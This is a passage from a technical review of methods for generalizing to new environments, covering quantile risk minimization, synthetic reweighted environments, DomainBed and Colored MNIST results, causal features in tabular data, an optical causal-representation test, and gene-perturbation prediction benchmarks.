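A different kind of restriction is to promise good predictions in most new environments. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that the training and test environments are independent draws from one distribution of environments. Each predictor then has a distribution of errors across environments. Their method minimises a chosen quantile of it:

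minimise t subject to P(error in a new environment ≤ t) ≥ α.

The method minimises the median error across environments at α = 0.5 and the worst-case error at α = 1. Anchor regression has a similar interpretation if X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that its objective then equals a quantile of the average squared error given A. The 95% quantile corresponds to γ = 3.84.

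With few training environments, the quantile has to come from a smoothed estimate of the error distribution. For example, if the errors in three environments are 1, 2 and 3, fitting a Gaussian gives a 95% quantile of about 3.6, which is higher than any observed error. Eastwood and colleagues usually smooth the errors without assuming a Gaussian shape, but their estimate also extends beyond the largest error. Three environments provide hardly any evidence for the assumed shape of the distribution in that range.

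According to the paper's main theorem, more samples per environment make the estimated errors more accurate, but making the stated probability more accurate requires more environments, no matter how many samples each one has.

As α approaches 1, the smoothed method increasingly penalises differences in error between environments, much like V-REx. Eastwood and colleagues prove that it recovers the causal coefficients of a linear model if the causal predictor has the same error in every environment and the environments differ enough. The first condition fails in the three-variable example, where the method would predict Y from its effect X₂, as V-REx would.

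One of the paper's tests uses iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. Each camera is an environment, and the task is to recognise 182 species. The table compares ordinary training with the quantile method by their loss on the test cameras.

| Method | Average loss | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
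| Quantile method, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The higher α gave the lower loss on the worst camera, as intended. The average loss was also lower, which is more surprising because ordinary training targets the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras may not come from the same distribution as the training ones. The second explanation would also undermine the probability guarantee. On a molecular dataset with 44,930 training environments, the average loss barely changed (0.051 for ordinary training and 0.053 at α = 0.99), but the worst loss fell from 16.0 to 7.2.

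### How many environments a probability statement needs

A short calculation gives the number of environments needed to support such a promise without any assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Take a predictor fixed beforehand and measure its error in m environments. Suppose that these and one new environment are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the m + 1 environments is equally probable. Each of them then has the same chance of producing the largest error, ignoring ties. The new environment is therefore worse than all m observed ones with probability

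1/(m + 1).

With four environments, the new error has a 20% probability of exceeding the largest observed one. To be 95% sure that it won't, we need 1/(m + 1) ≤ 0.05, so the number of environments m must be at least 19. To be 99% sure, we need at least 99. Collecting more samples from each environment doesn't change these numbers.

The predictor must be fixed beforehand because it usually has a lower error in the environments it was trained on, so those environments are not exchangeable with a new one. The 19 environments must therefore be separate from the training set, and a laboratory with only 19 in total has none left for training.

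The 95% also averages over the draw of the observed environments, and by bad luck all 19 might be easy ones. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of future environments will have errors below the largest observed error, we need 1 − 0.95ᵐ ≥ 0.95, where m is the number of observed environments, so m must be at least 59. Neither calculation bounds the error in the remaining environments.

Exchangeability is plausible for cameras placed at random in a forest, but much less plausible for a drug that a laboratory chooses because it differs from all earlier ones.

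### Synthetic environments from a single dataset

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, start from only one environment and create others by reweighting its data. They assume that

Y := g₀(X) + ε,

where g₀ is the causal predictor and ε is independent of g₀(X). The noise may still depend on other parts of X, so X can include effects of Y. Under this assumption, the average squared error of g₀ is the same whether it predicts a high or a low value. If we give more weight to the observations with high predictions, the average error of g₀ doesn't change. For many other predictors it does.

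The method turns this property into a penalty. For a candidate g and a threshold s, it compares the squared error that comes from observations with g(X) ≤ s with the amount expected if the error were the same at every predicted value:

E[(Y − g(X))² · 1{g(X) ≤ s}] − E[(Y − g(X))²] · P(g(X) ≤ s).

Here 1{g(X) ≤ s} equals 1 when the prediction is at most s and 0 otherwise. The penalty is the square of this difference, averaged over thresholds. The method minimises the ordinary squared error plus λ times the penalty.

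An additional assumption has to replace the missing environments. Yang and colleagues require E[g(X)ε] = 0 for every predictor g that has no penalty. The error of such a predictor is then

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(g₀(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ε),

which is smallest only when g equals g₀. With a growing λ and enough data, the method therefore approaches the causal predictor. The data from one environment cannot test this assumption, as the paper acknowledges.

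The assumption fails when X and Y are jointly Gaussian and least squares does not already give the causal predictor. The least-squares error is then independent of X, so the penalty for least squares is zero and the method selects it at every λ. This happens in the three-variable example with σ² = 10, where least squares relies mostly on the effect X₂. A second real environment would reveal the problem, although the synthetic ones would not.

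In a non-Gaussian simulation with one cause and one effect of Y, the method did much better. Ordinary regression had an error of 2.86 on data like the training data, and between 8.9 and 13.9 after three changes to how the effect depended on Y. With a very large λ, the method had an error of about 4.0 throughout, close to that of the causal predictor.

Yang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that does not need the additional assumption. For any λ, the objective equals the worst-case error over reweightings based on the predictor's own output, minus a penalty for large reweightings. Some of these reweightings use negative weights, so for real environments the objective may only be an upper bound. But reweighting leaves the relation between X and Y unchanged, so the average of Y given X is the best prediction in every reweighted environment, and a flexible ordinary regression already estimates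 it. The guarantee alone therefore gives little reason to accept a higher training error. The changes in the simulation did alter the relation between X and Y, so the success there came from recovering the causal predictor.

With several real environments, one can apply the penalty within each. The additional assumption then requires that every non-causal predictor is penalized in at least one environment. For linear predictors of Gaussian data, each environment gives the same equation as in invariant risk minimization, so a small number of environments can again leave misleading solutions.

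The paper's test on real data involves predicting the activity of one gene from nine others in single cells. The test set contains 50 interventions on other genes, chosen because ordinary regression had the largest prediction errors on them. The comparison includes DRIG, a method related to anchor regression that penalises the extra error in each intervention environment compared with untreated cells. The table gives the error in the worst of the 50 test environments, averaged over 20 random selections of training data.

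| Training interventions | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG with synthetic environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | – | – | 0.74 | – |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The synthetic environments helped most when there were few real environments, and DRIG had overtaken them by the time there were five training interventions. However, the researchers chose each method's settings using the test errors. Without any training interventions, the best λ was always the largest one they tried. They had no rule for choosing λ from the training data, so a laboratory with only untreated cells could not count on an error of 0.74.

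### The case for and against limited guarantees

A limited guarantee is useful mainly because it can hold even when the causal coefficients are unknown. A single anchor that shifts 100 variables in one direction provides far too little information to identify 100 causal effects, but anchor regression can still protect against stronger shifts in that direction. This suits a factory whose sensors drift in a familiar way, or a hospital that expects more of the seasonal variation it has already recorded. Using the causal predictor instead would require more environments and might increase their everyday error, in exchange for protection they don't need.

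Limited guarantees can also guide the next experiment. Kostin and colleagues suggest finding the possible causal coefficients under which the current predictor would perform worst, then choosing an intervention that reduces this risk. In the example with a slope of 1, one environment that shifts X would determine the causal effect of X and remove the need to guess C.

The strongest objection is that somebody has to choose the range. The training data show how strong past shifts were, but choosing γ requires a belief about future ones. Choosing too narrow a range can also do much more harm than choosing one that is too wide. In the anchor regression example, using the causal coefficient when no stronger shift comes raises the error from 3.67 to 5. Preparing for shifts up to 2.24 when a shift of 20 occurs raises it to about 37. For a system whose failures do serious harm, the causal predictor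 may be worth the higher error under ordinary conditions, if there are enough environments to find it.

Misjudging the direction of future shifts can do more harm than misjudging their strength. In the gene experiment of Kostin and colleagues, anchor regression lost its advantage over least squares as soon as some interventions targeted genes that had not been targeted in training. A larger γ would not have helped, because it only allows for stronger shifts in directions already present in the training data.

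Another limitation is that these methods are designed for prediction, while a biologist may want to know what an intervention will do. In the anchor regression example, the coefficient of 1.29 is a good choice for predicting Y under moderate shifts, but raising X by one unit raises Y by 1, not 1.29. Even for a small intervention, the biologist still needs the causal effect.

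## Tests on images, tabular data, a physical system and gene perturbations

A method can fail on real data because there were too few environments, an assumption was false, training went badly, or the test gave no advantage to the right answer. Few published tests can distinguish between these causes.

### Image classification with a few environments

The best-known test of invariance methods is DomainBed, a set of seven image-classification datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced it because researchers had been comparing methods under inconsistent conditions. One of the datasets, PACS, contains pictures in four styles, including photographs and cartoons. DomainBed trains a model on three styles, measures its accuracy on the fourth, and repeats this with each style held out. The number of training environments ranges from two to five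 across the seven datasets.

The first version compared nine methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) extended the comparison to fourteen methods and 58,000 trained models. They tried 20 random settings of each method for every test environment, and the table shows the accuracy under two ways of choosing one of those settings. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of a network's features across environments.

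| Method | All datasets, settings chosen on training environments | Colored MNIST, same choice | All datasets, settings chosen on the test environment | Colored MNIST, same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 51.5% | 68.7% | 57.8% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 52.0% | 66.9% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 51.8% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 51.5% | 69.2% | 58.6% |

With settings chosen on the training environments, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point, and none of the gains was statistically significant. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one had a larger effect, improving ordinary training by 3.7 points.

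In the Colored MNIST columns, the results depend heavily on how settings are chosen. Some settings of IRM removed much of the reliance on colour, but they could not be identified by accuracy on the training environments, because colour predicts the label well there. Selecting by training accuracy also favours penalty weights close to zero whenever the penalty lowers that accuracy, and a penalty method with such a weight can behave like ordinary training. Selecting by accuracy on the test environment avoids the problem, but a laboratory that faces a new environment has no test data from it.

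The third way of choosing settings is to hold out each training environment in turn and keep the settings that do best on the held-out ones. This is closer to the real goal, but it leaves one fewer environment for training. Colored MNIST has two training environments, so each trial model trains on only one, and there is no second environment to compare it with when computing an invariance penalty. IRM's accuracy there was 40.3%. Under this rule CORAL led ordinary training by 1.8 points on average, although the paper states that no method gained more than one point under any rule.

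DomainBed cannot show whether IRM failed for lack of environments, because it never varies their number while holding the rest fixed, and a penalty weight near zero would produce the same scores. Theory does predict failure. In the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, linear IRM needs more environments than there are environment-dependent features, so three environments can rule out at most two such features, and photographs surely differ from cartoons in more than two ways.

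Recent results look similar. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies on four of the DomainBed datasets. Ordinary training reached 59.8%, IRM 52.2% and CORAL 58.1%. Two newer methods, Fishr and SAGM, reached 60.8% and 61.9%. Ordinary training with a different network also reached 61.9%, so changing the network helped as much as the best of these methods.

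The IRM figure also shows how much implementation matters. On the same four datasets, the 2021 results average 59.8% for ordinary training and 57.3% for IRM. Both studies used the same type of network and chose settings on the training environments, so the five-point drop for IRM alone probably comes from tuning or optimisation.

Results on phone sensor data are similar to those on photographs. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives on such data, and none was significantly better than ordinary training overall. The largest average gain, 0.8 points, came from ERM++, a refined version of ordinary training.

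### Whether a benchmark can reward invariance

A model that ignores environment-dependent features has no advantage in test accuracy if those features remain useful in the test environment. In Colored MNIST, for example, a rule based on shape is right at most 75% of the time. If colour matched the label in 80% of the test images, a rule based on colour would be more accurate, and a benchmark built this way would rank the worse causal model first. The shape rule ranks first only when colour's accuracy falls below 75%.

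Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a test of benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a change of environment reveals a model's reliance on unstable features. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, that the unstable relation must reverse or become much weaker in the new environment.

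A benchmark that fails the conditions tends to show "accuracy on the line", where models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one. Salaudeen and colleagues found this pattern in most of the leading datasets they examined. These included image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of real-world datasets, as well as a set of online comments, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

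Despite this pattern, unstable features can still cause harm in practice. Stanford HAI describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on the tube. It would then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A test set with the same share of treated patients would not reveal the mistake.

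Averages can hide such failures even when the test set includes cases that would reveal them. Suppose 90% of test images have the usual background and 10% have a misleading one. A model that relies on the background scores 95% on the first group and 40% on the second, or 89.5% overall. A more robust model scores 90% and 70%, or 88% overall, and so looks worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that pooling different kinds of test examples can create accuracy on the line in this way, and develop a method for finding the hidden groups.

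DomainBed's own averages have the same weakness. With settings chosen on the test environment, IRM gained 9.9 points over ordinary training on Colored MNIST, the dataset whose colours reverse, but lost 13.3 points on DomainNet, a large collection of photographs and drawings, and between 0.3 and 3.4 points on each of the other five datasets. The overall average, a loss of 1.8 points, hides the large gain on Colored MNIST.

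These findings weaken the case against invariance methods but are not evidence for them. If invariance cannot improve a method's score on a benchmark, the method's success or failure there may have nothing to do with the number of environments.

### Changing the environments or the sample size

Colored MNIST is simple enough for researchers to vary one limit at a time. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) started with the usual three environments, only one of which reverses the link between colour and label. Adding a fourth environment where colour agreed with the label 70% of the time left the worst accuracy far below the typical accuracy. Adding one where they disagreed 80% of the time instead greatly narrowed the gap.

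Both versions have the same number of environments, so the difference must come from the kind of environment. The added environment that helped also makes the test easier, because colour is already misleading in part of the training data. The result shows the value of covering a wider range of environments, but not that a method can handle a reversal it has never seen.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varied the number of training images instead, using a version of Colored MNIST with different probabilities. Its reference model received the images in grey, so it could not use colour.

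| Training images | Ordinary training | IRM | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

IRM's gap to the reference fell from ten points to two, so a shortage of data, rather than a failure of invariance, caused most of the gap at 500 images. Ordinary training improved even more, which cut IRM's lead over it from three points to one.

Another way to locate the problem is to check whether a trained model is invariant. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) do this in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* by splitting a model's error into separate components. Many of the methods they tested achieved invariance across the training environments but lost it in new ones. In those cases, the optimiser had satisfied the invariance penalty, so stronger optimisation would not have helped. The cause was either too few training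 environments or the wrong invariance condition.

### Causal features in tabular data

Expert knowledge can replace the search for causal features. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research and medical advice to choose a small set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome. They also formed a wider set of "arguably causal" features, whose influence is plausible but uncertain or may run in both directions.

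One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the environments are groups defined by race. Of the 25 features, four count as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The wider set of 17 features includes obesity and diet. Six features, such as high blood pressure, are probably effects of diabetes.

Nastl and Hardt trained standard models on each set and tested them in a new environment. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the old and new environments, within the margin of error. The wider causal set also did at least as well as the narrow one. In seven tasks, models with only the narrow set did little more than predict the more common outcome. Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. The drop in accuracy between environments was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks.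 It was smaller with causal features in only one task, where the models using them simply predicted the more common outcome.

Too few environments cannot explain this result, because nobody used the environments to find the features. Nor can weak optimisation of an invariance penalty, because the models had no such penalty. The remaining possible explanations are that the data do not meet the theory's assumptions or that the test itself is flawed. Nastl and Hardt draw a similar conclusion, arguing that typical tabular data do not meet the assumptions, without disputing the theory.

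The theory requires a complete set of causes, and the expert sets are probably far from complete. For hospital mortality, the narrow set has five features out of 7,491. When a cause is missing, an effect of the outcome can improve prediction because it carries information about that cause. Suppose Y = A + H, where A is a recorded cause and H is an unrecorded one with variance 1. H has mean 0 in training and mean 2 in a new environment. Predicting Y by A gives an average squared error of 1 in training and 5 in the new environment. If the model also uses such an effect, D = Y + noise with variance 0.25, the best prediction in training is A + 0.8(D − A), and the error falls to 0.20 in training and 0.36 in the new environment.

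This may be why adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five of Nastl and Hardt's tasks that had such effects. On their own, these effects predicted the outcome no better than a constant in training and sometimes did very badly elsewhere.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the study did not check whether the chosen features had a stable relation to the outcome. Several of these features had an unstable relation, while some non-causal features had a stable one. On this view, the study tested whether the assumptions hold, not whether causal predictors transfer better when they do. The objection is fair, but it is little help to someone choosing features for a new hospital, because they cannot check whether a relation will be stable there.

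The changes between environments may also have been too mild. If one environment only reweights the data of another, ordinary training on all the features gives the best predictor for both, given enough data. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features became the best choice only under strong shifts, as expected from the work on anchor regression.

Nastl and Hardt also tested methods that learn from the environments. Only eight tasks had the two or more training environments that these methods need. IRM, V-REx and three related methods never improved on standard models trained on the wider causal set. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where they applied it. Its output is empty if the environments leave the parents of the outcome undisturbed. It is also empty if the environments change the outcome directly and no set of features is invariant,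 so we cannot tell from the empty outputs which limit was responsible.

### A physical system with known causes

Testing whether a method recovers latent variables requires knowing their true values, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses an optical experiment in which these values are known. A camera photographs a light source through two polarising filters. The latent variables are the five settings the researchers control: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained with the true settings as labels can predict all five from the images, so the images contain enough information to recover them.

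The researchers generated the settings from causal models that matched each method's assumptions. The causal structure was therefore artificial, and only the mixing function, which maps settings to images, was real. For comparison, they repeated each test with a simulator that produces similar images without noise.

The first method came from Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, who developed it for linear Gaussian causal models with nonlinear mixing. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments, one without interventions and one for each of the five latent variables. The theorem requires this number of environments.

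| Measure | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the true variables | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Average number of errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |

On the real images, the method recovered almost nothing, and five runs from different starting points gave very different graphs. The number of environments and the number of images were the same in both columns, so neither explains the difference. Gamella and colleagues attribute it to noise. The method assumes that each setting of the latent variables produces exactly one image, but the light flickers and the camera adds measurement errors. The theory can allow for noise that is added to the image, but the filters also change the strength of the noise, so that extension does not fit either.

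More images or interventions might still help the method tolerate noise, but the experiment did not test this. Even in simulation, a mean correlation of 0.89 is compatible with substantial mixing between variables, and the graph had two errors, although the theorem implies there would be none with unlimited data.

A second method compares different sets of measurements, or views, to find the latent variables that they share. It recovered the three brightness levels from the images and a set of light sensors. It failed to recover the filter angles from the images and an angle sensor, even though the sensor measures the angle almost exactly. The part of the network that processed the images had not learned the angles, although the same architecture could learn them when given labels. The method failed just as clearly on simulated images, so noise was not the main cause. It pools the data from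 all the environments, so the result doesn't show how many environments it would need.

The third method, CITRIS, uses sequences of images and information about which variable each intervention changed. Its learned variables predicted the matching true ones with an average score of 0.09 on the real images and 0.12 on the simulated ones, where 1 is perfect. Gamella and colleagues could not determine why the scores were so low. They had searched many settings, reproduced the original experiments and consulted the developers of the other two methods, but could not rule out the architecture or the number of samples as the cause. They omitted the original procedure's step of selecting models with the true latent variables, because those variables would be unavailable in a real application.

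Gamella and colleagues stress that success in this system would not guarantee success elsewhere. Failure is still informative because the optics are so simple. A microscope image of a cell, by contrast, depends on far more than five variables, and no one can set them at will.

### Predicting the effects of gene perturbations

Gene experiments provide many environments but few samples in each, the reverse of most image benchmarks. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) used two screens with 1,543 and 1,092 perturbations, where each perturbation is a separate environment. Each screen measured over 170,000 cells, or about 110 to 160 cells per perturbation. Several of the latent-variable methods in earlier sections used 100,000 samples per environment in simulations with ten or fewer latent variables.

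The first of two common prediction tasks is to predict the effect of perturbing two genes together, given data on each alone. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) proves that this is possible for combinations of observed interventions with different latent targets. Soft interventions leave some latent variables mixed with their causes, but all the models that remain possible make the same prediction for such a combination. The paper also applies a variational autoencoder based on this result to gene-perturbation data. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and does not cover interventions on new targets.

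The second task is to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that no experimenter has perturbed before. Adding training environments does not solve this problem, because a new gene is by definition a new target. The model needs other information about the gene. GEARS, a deep learning model, gets this information from a network of known relations between genes. In its original tests on single-gene perturbations, it did better than an earlier deep learning model, a model that spread effects along an inferred network, and a baseline that assumed no change.

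In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep learning models with stronger but deliberately simple baselines. Five were foundation models, which researchers train on large collections of cell data and then adapt to a task. None of the seven models beat the baselines at predicting the effects of single or double perturbations.

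For a pair of genes, the natural baseline adds the two single effects together. For unseen genes, *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* (2025) gives the formula of the linear baseline,

X ≈ GWPᵀ + b.

Each row of G describes a gene whose activity the experimenters measured, each row of P describes a perturbation, and the model learns the matrix W that connects them. The model can then make a prediction for a new perturbation from its description.

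*Systema* (2025) tested three deep models, including GEARS, on ten datasets from five cell lines. Predicting the average of all perturbed cells, regardless of which gene was perturbed, worked about as well as the deep models. One reason may be that perturbed cells share some differences from untreated cells, so a model can score well without learning anything specific to the gene. The benchmark would then have the same flaw as an image benchmark that doesn't penalise reliance on the background.

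Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep models. A 2026 follow-up, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, reports a similar result on four datasets for a different task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says that foundation models do better on some measures in several recent benchmarks, and that "the jury is still out".

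These comparisons barely test the identifiability theorems, because most of the models compared do not try to recover causal latent variables. They also can't distinguish the effect of having too few environments from that of having too few cells, since none varied one while holding the other fixed. They do show that accurate predictions for pairs of perturbations are weak evidence of a correct causal representation. If each perturbation shifts some latent variables by a fixed amount, and both the causal model and the mixing are linear, the average effect of a pair is exactly the sum of the single effects, whatever the causal graph. The additive baseline then predicts the average effect perfectly, so even a model that had recovered every latent variable could only match it.

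The informative pairs of perturbations are those whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose Z₁ has mean 1 and Z₂ := Z₁ + noise. Silencing Z₁ by setting it to 0 lowers the average of Z₂ from 1 to 0, and silencing Z₂ does the same. The additive baseline predicts an average of −1 when both are silenced, but the true value is 0. A causal model that treated the interventions as hard would correctly predict 0. A benchmark of such pairs, with many cells for each single perturbation, would be a much better test of whether a model had learned the causal structure.
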